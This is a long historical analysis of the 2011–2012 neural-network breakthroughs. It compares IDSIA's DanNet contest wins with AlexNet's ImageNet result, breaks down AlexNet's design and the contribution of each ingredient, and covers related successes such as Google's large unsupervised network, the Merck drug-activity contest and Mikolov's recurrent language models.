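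The German traffic-sign contest is the best documented of the four. Its organizers took 51,840 images of 43 kinds of sign from about ten hours of video filmed from a moving car. More than 20 teams entered an online first round. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that the top two both used convolutional networks. IDSIA got 98.98% right, and Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University got 98.97%, a difference of one or two images out of more than 12,500. At this stage, IDSIA's entry averaged the outputs of a convolutional network and a smaller, ordinary network trained on hand-designed features.

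Sermanet and LeCun's network sent the outputs of both its first and last stages directly to the classifier, which therefore received fine detail as well as overall shape. LeCun (2011) reports in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* that a larger version later reached 99.17% accuracy on the first-round test.

For the final in August 2011, IDSIA dropped the hand-designed features and averaged the outputs of 25 convolutional networks. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) compared the entries with people shown the same images.

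| Entrant | Signs misread |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, 25 convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best person | 0.78% |
| Average person | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, one convolutional network | 1.69% |
| 500 decision trees with hand-designed features | 3.86% |
| Linear classifier with hand-designed features | 4.32% |

The networks misclassified about 68 of the 12,630 images, half as many as the average person, but the best person misclassified only about 99. The test conditions were also odd for people, who saw small, sometimes blurred cutouts without the surrounding road and had to click on the right category. A single overexposed right-of-way sign, which the car had filmed repeatedly as it drove past, caused more than 15% of the networks' errors. People had no trouble with that kind of sign because of its unusual diamond shape.

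Two teams on different continents, each using its own programs, had beaten every other method with convolutional networks. This is good evidence that the approach did not depend on one group's skill. IDSIA did borrow one of its methods for adjusting contrast in the final from Sermanet and LeCun, but the two teams had already reached almost the same accuracy in the first round.

### Two medical contests and the question of dates

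The third and fourth contests involved microscope images. At the biomedical imaging conference ISBI in 2012, programs had to mark the membranes of nerve cells in electron microscope images. They had to decide for every pixel whether it belonged to a membrane, so one image provided many labeled examples. Schmidhuber (2012) claimed first place on all three of the contest's measures "by a large margin" in *Fast Deep Neural Nets Excel in Visual Pattern Recognition Competitions*, an announcement to a computational neuroscience mailing list. In the fourth contest, at the pattern-recognition conference ICPR, programs had to find dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. Schmidhuber (2021) describes it in an anniversary essay, *2011*, as a contest on detecting objects in large images, which is a different task from naming the one object in a small picture. He gives no figures for his lead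 in either contest, so these two wins are weaker evidence than the traffic-sign result.

Hsu places all four wins in 2011, but two came in 2012. The anniversary essay dates the wins to May and August 2011 and March and September 2012. Some of these dates are uncertain. Schmidhuber's 2012 announcement puts the Chinese contest in June, and the index rankdblp dates the conference to September, so May and June presumably both refer to an evaluation held beforehand. For the traffic-sign final, the essay gives both August 6 and August 2. The publication record for *A committee of neural networks for traffic sign classification* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) shows that the conference ended on August 5, so August 2 is more likely.

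DanNet won its first two contests about a year or more before AlexNet won ImageNet, but it won its last only weeks before.

### Why vision researchers were not persuaded

Many vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher skeptical of neural networks, told Hinton that convincing the field would require results on the real-world datasets it used. DanNet's four contest wins did not meet that condition, because none of the contests involved recognizing everyday objects in ordinary photographs.

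Hsu's explanation, that the datasets were too small, fits the traffic-sign dataset. Its 51,840 images show only about 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each taken as a car approached, which made many of the images nearly the same.

The training database of Chinese characters had about three quarters as many images as ImageNet's contest and almost four times as many categories, so size does not explain why results on it made so little impression. But each image showed only a single character, already cut out of its text, with no background, shadows or change of viewpoint. Vision researchers could not tell from success on these images whether a network could find a dog on a cluttered sofa.

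Traffic signs were harder to dismiss because the photographs came from real roads in varying light. But the organizers had located every sign and marked its edges, and road authorities design signs to be easy to tell apart. Older methods also did well. The linear classifier in the final got 95.7% of the signs right with far less computation than the networks. Even a version of Sermanet and LeCun's network with random features got 97.3% right in the first-round test. IDSIA made only about a seventh as many errors as the best entry without a neural network, but its lead in accuracy was 3.3 percentage points. Simple methods had left little room for improvement, so that lead was less striking than the ten points by which AlexNet later won.

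Most vision researchers would also have had to look outside their usual conferences to find the work. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Ciresan, Meier and colleagues), the main paper on DanNet, appeared in 2011 at IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. The traffic-sign paper appeared at a neural-network conference, and the first contest win came at a document-analysis conference. According to Schmidhuber, even the *New York Times* mentioned the traffic-sign win, but the group did not present DanNet at CVPR, the leading vision conference, until the summer of 2012.

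That paper had the best evidence so far, including the 39% cut in errors on CIFAR-10. It might have changed some minds, but AlexNet won only a few months later, before other groups had much time to try the method. The field's lack of interest in 2011 therefore does not show that it would have kept ignoring convolutional networks if Toronto had not entered the contest.

### Was AlexNet a later version of DanNet?

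Schmidhuber argues that DanNet started the change and that AlexNet was a similar network that came later. He points out that his group had already won four contests with a deep convolutional network trained on graphics cards. AlexNet used two techniques that DanNet lacked. Its units replaced negative sums with zero, and its training randomly switched off some units, a method called dropout. Schmidhuber accepts that both helped but says that neither was necessary for winning vision contests. In his view, the only really important task at the time was using graphics cards to train known kinds of network much faster.

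He has a strong case about which technical work came first. By early 2011 DanNet had the same basic combination of stacked filters, max-pooling, fully connected layers, altered training images and backpropagation on graphics cards. His claim to be first applies to winning image contests with such a network, since earlier convolutional networks had run on graphics cards and DanNet took max-pooling from earlier work. Sermanet and LeCun's near-tie in the traffic-sign contest also makes it hard to credit the method to IDSIA alone.

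The usual reply is that the size of AlexNet and its dataset made it a different kind of achievement. AlexNet had 60 million weights, while the layer sizes in IDSIA's 2012 paper imply about 1.7 million for its CIFAR-10 network and 3.5 million for the one that read Chinese characters. Hsu writes that AlexNet was the first to combine deep networks, big datasets and graphics cards. This is more accurate if a big dataset means a large and varied set of photographs rather than just a large number of labeled images, because IDSIA trained on nearly a million Chinese characters.

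Schmidhuber's survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), is more restrained on this point than his later essay. It says that by 2011 deep networks could rival people in "important limited visual domains." ImageNet covered a broader domain, so a win there gave vision researchers a reason to abandon their own methods that a win on road signs had not given them.

The dispute also matters for judging how much the 2012 result depended on the Toronto team. If Schmidhuber is right that fast training was the only important step left, then at least one other group had taken it by early 2011, and more than one team could have reached AlexNet's accuracy. If the Toronto team had to solve new problems to get a network working at ImageNet's scale, DanNet's wins are weaker evidence of how soon another team would have done the same.

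### Could DanNet have won on ImageNet?

The computing power to train on ImageNet probably already existed. IDSIA's graphics-card program took 3.4 hours to make one pass through the Chinese characters, compared with several days on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, shrunk to the same 48 × 48 pixels, would have taken about 4.3 hours, and twenty passes less than four days.

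At that size, however, many photographs would have lost the details that separate one breed of dog from another. If the photographs had been five times as wide and high, the filters would have had to cover about 25 times as many positions. Twenty passes would then have taken around three months on one card. IDSIA had a computer with four cards, and its program could skip positions to save time. A serious attempt was therefore possible in 2011, though it would have occupied much of the group's equipment.

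It is harder to say whether DanNet would have been accurate enough. On CIFAR-10, IDSIA's averaged networks made 39% fewer errors than the best rival. On ImageNet, AlexNet's error of 16.4% was 37% lower than the 26.2% of the best entry without a neural network. These two margins are close, and both come from photographs of real objects, which makes a win for DanNet plausible. But CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and methods can differ in how well they handle a thousand. The CIFAR-10 margin also comes from the 2012 networks, while the January 2011 version made only 4% fewer errors than its rival.

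A larger network would also have raised the risk of overfitting. In the 2011 experiments on CIFAR-10, going from 100 to 300 grids per layer cut the error from 20.3% to 19.5%, but 400 brought no further improvement. ImageNet's larger training set would have justified more weights, but DanNet relied mainly on altered images and averaging to limit overfitting, and averaging several networks would have been slow if each took weeks to train. Schmidhuber's remark that dropout was unnecessary is true of the contests his group won, but the winning networks were a small fraction of AlexNet's size.

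## The Toronto entry of 2012 and what was new in it

AlexNet grew out of cuda-convnet, a program that Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at Toronto, had written to train convolutional networks on an Nvidia graphics card. He had first used it on CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 pixel photographs are much smaller than ImageNet's.

### How the entry came about

According to Hsu, the push toward ImageNet came from Ilya Sutskever, another Toronto graduate student, who believed that neural networks would keep improving as they got more data. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on graphics cards, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Geoffrey Hinton led the project.

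Hinton was also looking for a test that vision researchers would accept. Jitendra Malik had told him to use datasets the field respected, and first suggested PASCAL VOC. Hinton thought it was too small, so Malik suggested the ImageNet contest. Malik has said he likes to think the conversation helped inspire the entry. His account is consistent with Hsu's, since ImageNet offered both the data Sutskever wanted and the skeptical audience Hinton wanted.

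The group already knew from its speech experiments what graphics cards could do. Understanding AI quotes Hinton recalling that, after the 2009 speech results, he told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one. Nvidia said no. For ImageNet, the team used two GeForce GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each at launch, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

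Krizhevsky extended his program to use more than one card, then spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. A full run of the final version took five to six days, so the machine could have completed only 60 to 70 in a year. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever had the idea and Krizhevsky made it work.

This account appeared thirteen years after the contest and relies partly on the participants. Hinton reviewed the text and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications. Its description of the early decisions is therefore less certain than the technical details, which the team published at the time.

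Hsu asked Krizhevsky in 2020 whether the Computer History Museum could publish AlexNet's source code. Google owned the code because it had bought the company the three men formed after the contest, and the negotiations took five years. The museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) announced the release on March 20, 2025. Hsu points out that many of the programs already online under the name AlexNet were reconstructions based on the paper. The team had made cuda-convnet public by the time the paper came out, so other researchers could build on Krizhevsky's work long before the museum's release.

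### The network layer by layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue, describes a network with eight layers of weights. The program shrinks each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central square, and subtracts the average of all the training photographs. The network receives a 224 × 224 pixel piece of the result, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all.

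| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 96 grids of 55 × 55 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 256 grids of 27 × 27 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 384 grids of 13 × 13 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 384 grids of 13 × 13 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 256 grids of 13 × 13 | 442,000 |
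| 6 | 4,096 units | 4,096 numbers | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units | 4,096 numbers | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 units | 1,000 scores | 4.1 million |

The third number in each filter's size is the number of grids it takes as input, so a first-layer filter covers all three colors. These filters move four pixels at a time. The published sizes are slightly inconsistent, since 55 positions require an input 227 pixels wide. Max-pooling after the first, second and fifth layers shrinks the grids, the last time to 6 × 6. The sixth layer therefore receives 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 numbers, and each of its 4,096 units has a weight for every number.

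The last layer turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With only three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%.

The five layers of filters have less than 4% of the weights but do more than 90% of the multiplications. The first layer uses each of its 35,000 weights at 3,025 positions, which takes about 105 million multiplications per image. The sixth layer has a thousand times as many weights but uses each only once per image. Training speed therefore depended mostly on how fast the program could apply filters, and making that fast was Krizhevsky's specialty. The danger of overfitting was greatest in the last three layers, which had almost all the weights.

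Each GTX 580 had 3 GB of memory, too little for the network the team wanted, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters and units on each of two cards. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, a filter reads only the grids on its own card, so the second layer's filters read 48 grids rather than 96. The third layer and the last three read from both cards. This kept traffic between the cards low enough not to slow training much.

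The program adjusted the weights after every 128 images, using the rule

change = 0.9 × previous change − learning rate × (slope + 0.0005 × weight)

where the slope is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, averaged over the 128 images. Suppose a weight is 0.4, its previous change was −0.002, the slope is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The new change is 0.9 × (−0.002) − 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.0002), or about −0.0028. Carrying over most of the previous change smooths out differences between one batch of images and the next. The last term pulls every weight slightly toward zero. People usually add it to limit overfitting, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also lowered the error on the training images.

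The learning rate started at 0.01. The team manually divided it by ten whenever the error on a separate set of photographs stopped falling, which happened three times. Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs, or some 840,000 adjustments to the network's weights.

All the weights started as small random numbers. In slides for the contest workshop in Florence, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) stressed that training was "entirely supervised," with no pretraining. They still expected pretraining to help in larger networks.

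### Why different error rates are in circulation

AlexNet's most quoted result, a top-5 error of 15.3%, came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were trained on extra data.

| System | Photographs | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 2012 contest | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged | 2012 contest | 16.4% |
| One larger network with extra data | 2012 contest | 16.6% |
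| Seven networks averaged, two with extra data | 2012 contest | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | 2012 contest | 26.2% |
| One network | 2010 contest | 17.0% |
| Best published method without a neural network | 2010 contest | 25.7% |

The larger network had a sixth layer of filters. The team trained it first on all of ImageNet as of fall 2011, about 15 million labeled photographs in 22,000 categories, and then on the contest's categories. The two figures for single networks on the 2012 photographs come from the validation set, a separate set whose labels entrants had. The organizers kept the test labels secret, but the team found that its error rates on the two sets differed by no more than 0.1 points.

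The 17.0% comes from the 2010 contest. The team ran most of its experiments on that contest's data because it was the only one whose test labels were public. On the conference's web page, the abstract of the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues gives 18.9% on the 2010 photographs and 500,000 units instead of 650,000, presumably because it describes an earlier version of the network.

The Toronto team reached an error rate of 16.4% using only the supplied data, which is the fairest figure to compare with the other teams' results. It is 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. A single network would still have won by eight points, so averaging networks and using extra data only widened the lead. The 2017 prologue's claim that the entry almost halved the error is somewhat overstated, since even the entry's best result, 15.3%, is only 42% below 26.2%.

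The next three teams after Toronto, all experienced, had similar error rates and used almost the same method. In ImageNet's published results, Tokyo had 26.2%, Oxford 27.0%, and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA 27.1%. All three used Fisher vectors with linear classifiers. The Xerox team estimated that a better way of training its classifiers had improved its result by only about two points since 2011.

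AlexNet also beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, according to ImageNet's own analysis. In a second task, which required drawing a box around the object as well as naming it, Toronto's error rate with the supplied data was 34.2% and Oxford's was 50.0%.

The team also tested a network on an older version of ImageNet, with 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories. The network's top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published method. This 20-point lead fits Sutskever's belief that networks gain more from additional data than other methods do. But a harder task also leaves more room for a large lead, so the comparison doesn't show whether the additional data caused it. On the contest photographs, training on twelve times as many images (and adding a layer) cut a single network's error by only 1.6 points.

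### Where each ingredient came from

The team considered rectified linear units the most important feature of the design. These units replace negative sums with zero. The standard alternative, tanh, squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. For a sum of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so hardly any of the error signal passes back through the unit during backpropagation. A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for any positive sum.

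Krizhevsky and colleagues took rectified linear units from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. In their test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with these units reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as one with tanh. If the same factor applied to ImageNet, a run of five to six days would have taken about a month with tanh. Krizhevsky could then have tried only about a dozen full-size designs in a year.

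Dropout was the newest ingredient. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it on July 3, less than three months before the contest entry. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were among the five people who wrote the paper. For each training image, dropout switches off each unit in a layer with a probability of one half. After training, all the units are on, so the program halves their outputs to keep the sums about the size they were during training.

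Dropout is meant to stop units from relying too closely on one another. For example, one unit might respond to carpets as well as dogs, and a second might learn to cancel that mistake for the particular carpets in the training photographs. The correction would then fail on a new carpet. Because dropout can remove either unit at any training step, each has to learn something useful by itself. Dropout also works like averaging a huge number of networks that share their weights, but takes far less computation than training them separately. AlexNet used it in the sixth and seventh layers, which roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

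The best measurement of dropout's effect comes from an earlier ImageNet network, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues trained on one graphics card in four days. Without dropout, its first guess was wrong on 48.6% of the photographs, compared with 45.7% for the best published method. With dropout, the error was 42.4%, so a network trained on a single card had beaten every published result before the contest took place.

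Altering the training images was an old technique. LeCun's group had done it with digits in the 1990s, and DanNet depended on it. The Toronto program cut a random 224 × 224 piece out of each 256 × 256 photograph and sometimes mirrored it. With 32 positions in each direction and two orientations, each photograph yields 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions, although most are nearly identical. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no figure for the benefit, but they write that without these versions they would have had to use much smaller networks.

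The program also shifted each photograph's colors slightly, following the ways in which red, green and blue vary together across the training set, because a change in lighting does not change what an object is. This reduced the share of wrong first guesses by more than one percentage point. The computer's main processor prepared the altered images while the graphics cards trained on the previous batch, so they added no training time. To classify a new photograph, the network averaged its predictions for crops from the four corners and the center, and for their mirror images.

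Response normalization makes the filters at each position compete. It divides a filter's output *a* by an amount that depends on the squared outputs of five neighboring filters, including its own:

normalized output = *a* / (2 + 0.0001 × sum of the five squares)^0.75

Local response normalization reduces a filter's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same position. An output of 10 becomes 5.9 if the four neighbouring filters give zero, but 1.1 if each of them gives 200. The method resembles one that Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and others had published in 2009. In the 2012 network, it lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error of a four-layer network from 13% to 11%. DanNet's designers had needed to average eight networks to reach a similar error of 11.2%.

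AlexNet used max-pooling, as DanNet had, but its blocks overlapped because they were three outputs wide and placed two apart. Its depth wasn't new either, since some of the speech networks had more layers, but it did matter. Removing any one of the middle layers of filters raised the share of wrong first guesses by about two percentage points.

The team trained a one-card network with half as many filters in most layers to see what the second card added. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower. The gap would probably have been larger if the one-card network had been half the size throughout, but it kept its last layers, which hold most of the weights, at full size.

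| Ingredient | Earlier use | Cut in wrong first guesses | Cut in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | None before July 2012 | 6.2 points, in the earlier network | – |
| Averaging five networks | DanNet and others | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Second card | Own design, somewhat like DanNet's separate networks | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Averaging ten pieces of each photograph | – | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
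| Response normalization | Related method in 2009 | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Color shifts | – | Over 1 point | – |
| Overlapping pooling | – | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

These figures give a rough idea of which techniques AlexNet needed to win. On the 2010 photographs, a single network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time. If the effects add up, the error without the second card, normalization, color shifts, overlapping pooling and averaging over ten pieces would have been about 43.5%, still better than the 45.7% of the best published method. Removing dropout as well would have raised the error to about 50%, worse than that method.

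The effects probably don't simply add up. A team without dropout would also have chosen a smaller network or averaged several. Averaging five networks cut AlexNet's error by 2.6 points, and the same reduction would have put the July network without dropout at about 46%, level with the best published method. DanNet's designers, who relied on averaging, might therefore have tied on ImageNet in 2011 rather than led by ten points in top-5 error. A tie would have been remarkable for a first attempt, but vision researchers could easily have ignored it.

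### Assembly or invention?

AlexNet mostly combined existing parts. Filters trained with backpropagation dated from 1989, and rectified units and max-pooling on graphics cards from 2010. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, apart from being far larger. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets."

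That expectation supports the view that the result was overdue. AlexNet won by a wide margin, so if accuracy rose with computing power and data, somebody with slower graphics cards could have trained a smaller network earlier and still won by a few points.

In the 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the change in computer vision overdue. They mean that the field should have changed its mind sooner, not that the network could have existed in the 1990s. They write that neural networks needed far more labeled data and computing power than researchers had in the 1980s, and they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" in the epilogue. If they are right, the result could have been overdue by at most about three years.

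One reason to think the entry took rare skill is that its parts depended on one another. A network with 60 million weights overfitted even on 1.2 million photographs, so it needed dropout. Dropout doubled the number of training steps, which made rectified units and fast code more valuable. The network did not fit on one graphics card, so Krizhevsky had to split it across two and work out which layers should exchange data between them. Someone who got one of these steps wrong might have seen a mediocre result after a week of training and concluded that neural networks were unsuited to photographs.

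The July network weakens this argument somewhat. It ran on one graphics card and already beat the best published method by more than three points, so the team did not have to get everything right to win. But that network also came from Toronto, some months into the project, and nobody knows how many failures preceded it.

Other groups with similar equipment did not enter the contest, not even Scherer and Behnke, who had wanted to train on large sets of natural photographs. The cards were cheap, so the main requirement was a year of a skilled programmer's time. Spending it on neural networks was a serious risk for a student in computer vision. According to the prologue, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky had a supervisor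 who had promoted neural networks for decades, a colleague who was sure the project would work, and a fast program he had already written.

Dropout is the hardest ingredient to fit into either account. It needed no new hardware, and somebody could have tried it on LeNet in the 1990s, when it might have been useful for small datasets. But nobody had published it before July 2012, so not all the methods behind AlexNet's full ten-point lead had been available for years. How much the result depended on Toronto therefore varies with the counterfactual. If Krizhevsky had skipped the contest, any other team could have read about dropout that summer and used it in 2013. If Hinton's group had not existed, that team would have had to find another way to control overfitting, without the 2010 paper on rectified units or Krizhevsky's public code.

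## Other successes of 2012 and how independent they all were

AlexNet was one of several neural networks that beat established methods around 2012. Earlier that year, a team from Stanford and Google had trained a much larger network than AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. In the autumn, another Toronto team won a contest to predict how strongly molecules act on drug targets. A student in Brno had been beating the standard models of language with neural networks since 2010. If all these groups worked independently, somebody else would probably have matched AlexNet soon, but the list is much weaker evidence of that if most of them relied on Hinton and his students.

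### Google's network on 16,000 processor cores

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images. They posted a first version in December 2011 and presented the work at a conference in Edinburgh in June 2012. They trained the network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, with each frame shrunk to 200 × 200 pixels.

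The network repeats the same three steps three times. First, each filter processes an 18 × 18 pixel patch. Then each pooling unit squares the filter outputs in a 5 × 5 neighborhood, adds them up and takes the square root, so outputs of 3 and 4 among zeros give 5. Finally, the network subtracts the local average and divides by the local contrast, which makes the result depend less on lighting.

Training adjusted the filters so that the program could reconstruct each image from their outputs, while a penalty kept most of the pooling units close to zero. Unlike a convolutional network, this one had separate weights at every position, so it had about a billion weights, roughly 17 times as many as AlexNet.

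No single machine could train a network of this size in a reasonable time. The team split the weights across 169 machines and ran five copies of the network, each on a fifth of the images. The copies sent their adjustments to shared servers without waiting for one another, so one slow machine did not delay the rest. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 130 years on a single core.

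The researchers then looked for the single unit whose output best separated faces from other images. That unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When they removed the frames with faces and trained again, the best unit scored 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. Other units responded to human bodies and cat faces.

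For object recognition, Le and colleagues added a classifier and trained the whole network on ImageNet's labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "ImageNet" usually refers to the contest's 1,000 categories, but this test used the far larger full collection. The table shows how often the first guess was right.

| Version of ImageNet | Best earlier method | Network, labels only | Network, with pretraining |
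|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, about 9 million images in 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| 2011, about 14 million images in 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The team advertised the 15.8% as a 70% improvement, which is correct but flattering. On the older version of ImageNet, the network led by only 2.5 percentage points, and without pretraining it fell behind. Part of its large lead on 22,000 categories may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

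AlexNet's designers also tested a network on the 2009 version of ImageNet, where it made a third fewer top-5 errors than the best published method. On the same version, Google's network made only 3% fewer errors than the method it was compared with. Google's figure counts errors on the first guess, which are harder to reduce, but the Toronto network was probably still well ahead.

So months before the contest, a team with ImageNet's labels and enormous computing power had not produced anything like AlexNet's lead. Part of the problem may have been that the team's network used separate weights at every position, so a filter that learned to recognize an ear in one corner could not recognize one elsewhere. Le and colleagues chose this design so that the network could learn to tolerate other changes besides shifts. But they had already shown that a deep network trained on pixels could beat hand-designed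 features on ImageNet. They had good reason to continue, and shared weights would have been an obvious thing to try.

### The Merck contest

Drug companies use computer models to predict how strongly a molecule will act on a target, such as an enzyme, so that chemists can test the most promising molecules first. In 2012 Merck offered 15 of its data sets on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. Each covered about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules.

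Thousands of numbers described each molecule, and many were counts of how often two kinds of atom occur a certain number of bonds apart. Merck disguised the names of these descriptors to stop competitors from reconstructing the molecules, so knowing chemistry was little help. Competitors trained their models on the first 75% of the molecules Merck had tested and had to predict the results for the rest. This is harder than predicting the results for a random quarter, because a company's later molecules can differ a lot from its earlier ones.

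Ma, Sheridan and colleagues give Merck's account of the result in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*. They scored predictions with R², which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Merck's usual method, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a mean R² of 0.42, and the winning entry had 0.49. Ma and colleagues admit that the improvement may not look large, but say they had seldom seen any method beat their usual one so consistently in ten years.

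*Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015) puts the improvement at nearly 17%, which matches these two numbers. *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) puts it at about 15%.

The winning entry combined deep networks with two other methods, but Ma and colleagues credit the networks with most of the gain. Some were multitask networks, which have a separate output for each data set but use the same hidden layers for all of them. If Merck had tested a molecule on only one target, the program compared only the output for that target with the measurement. The resulting adjustments still changed the shared layers, so a data set with 2,000 molecules could benefit from what the network had learned from one with 50,000.

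Overfitting was a serious danger. A typical network described by Ma and colleagues had 8,000 descriptors and three hidden layers of 2,000 units, with over 24 million weights in total. The largest data set provided about 37,500 molecules for training, or one for every 640 weights. Networks had been popular in this field in the 1990s, but according to Dahl and colleagues they usually had a single small hidden layer, often with 20 to 50 units. To train much larger networks on so little data, the winners used dropout, which Hinton's group had published that July.

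The Merck result was not independent of AlexNet. Hinton's student George Dahl led the winning team, which also included Hinton. Dahl had trained the deep network for Bing voice search. *Dropout*, a talk at a 2012 machine-learning conference, presented the records in object recognition and drug activity as two successes of the same technique.

### Recurrent networks in Brno

The standard language model in a speech recognizer estimates which word is likely to come next by counting how often short sequences of words occur in a large collection of text. A model that counts five-word sequences can use only the previous four words.

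Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, used a network that reads one word at a time and feeds the outputs of its hidden layer back in along with the next word. Each hidden unit computes

new output = *f*(weight of the current word + sum of recurrent weights × previous outputs)

where *f*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

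This lets the network keep information for a long time. For example, a network processing the sentence "The dogs that I saw yesterday bark" might have a unit whose only recurrent weight is a 6 on its own previous output. The unit's input weight is 6 for "dogs" and −3 for each of the next four words. If the unit starts at 0.05, "dogs" raises it to *f*(6 + 6 × 0.05), or 0.998. The next word lowers it to *f*(−3 + 6 × 0.998), or 0.95, and it is still at about 0.93 just before the verb. The network can therefore give "bark" a higher probability than "barks," although "dogs" is five words back, too far for the counting model to use.

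Mikolov and colleagues combined such a network with a counting model and tested the pair on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives the word error rate.

| Words of training text | Counting model alone | With a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 million | 15.1% | 14.0% |
| 6.4 million | 13.5% | 11.7% |

The advantage grew with the amount of text, though the network in the last row was also larger. Averaging three networks that kept learning during the test lowered the error to 11.1%, a cut of 18%. On recordings of meetings, the best combination reduced the error only from 24.1% to 22.8%. The rival model there was based on counts of word sequences in more than a billion words, while the networks had trained on just 5.4 million words because training on more would have taken too long.

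The largest *Journal* networks took several weeks to train. Mikolov and colleagues mention using only one thing to speed up the work, a standard library for matrix arithmetic, so they apparently did not need graphics cards. They did not need labels either, since the right answer is the next word in the text.

Mikolov had started before deep networks succeeded in speech recognition. His master's thesis in Brno, *Modelování jazyka v rozpoznávání češtiny* (2007), included a neural language model, which he tested on about 1.2 million words of spoken Czech. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (2012), he writes that he built on the work of Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, who had published a neural language model about a decade earlier. Bengio's first version took almost a week on 40 processors to make a single pass through 14 million words.

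Mikolov spent several months in Bengio's laboratory and also visited Johns Hopkins University. He does not mention a stay in Toronto.

In June 2012 Mikolov's supervisor, Cernocky (2012), wrote that Microsoft and Google had invited Mikolov to give talks and that he would spend the summer at Microsoft Research. The next month Zweig (2012), a Microsoft researcher who refereed his thesis, called it "very important and influential." Although the Brno work had started separately, it would not have stayed that way for long.

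### Who worked with whom

| Success | Group | Method | Hardware | Source of labels | Links to Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds, 2009 | Toronto | Pretrained deep network | Graphics cards | Transcribed sentences | Toronto's own work |
| Language models, from 2010 | Brno | Recurrent network | Ordinary processors | None needed | No direct link |
| Speech recognition, 2011–2012 | Microsoft, Google, IBM | Deep network in an existing recognizer | Graphics cards at Microsoft | Transcripts, aligned by older recognizers | Hinton's students |
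| Image contests, 2011–2012 | IDSIA | Convolutional networks | Graphics cards | Contest organizers | No direct link |
| Full ImageNet collection, 2012 | Stanford and Google | Pretrained network with separate weights at each position | 16,000 processor cores | Paid workers on Mechanical Turk | Pretraining, one co-author |
| ImageNet contest, 2012 | Toronto | Convolutional network with dropout | Two graphics cards | Paid workers on Mechanical Turk | Toronto's own work |
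| Drug activity, 2012 | Toronto | Multitask networks with dropout | Graphics cards in Merck's later tests | Merck's laboratory tests | Toronto's own work |

Three of the seven rows are Toronto's own work. The speech recognition row covers three companies, but according to Deng and colleagues, the first deep speech networks to show big improvements all used "minor variations of the same successful recipe," the one Toronto had presented in 2009.

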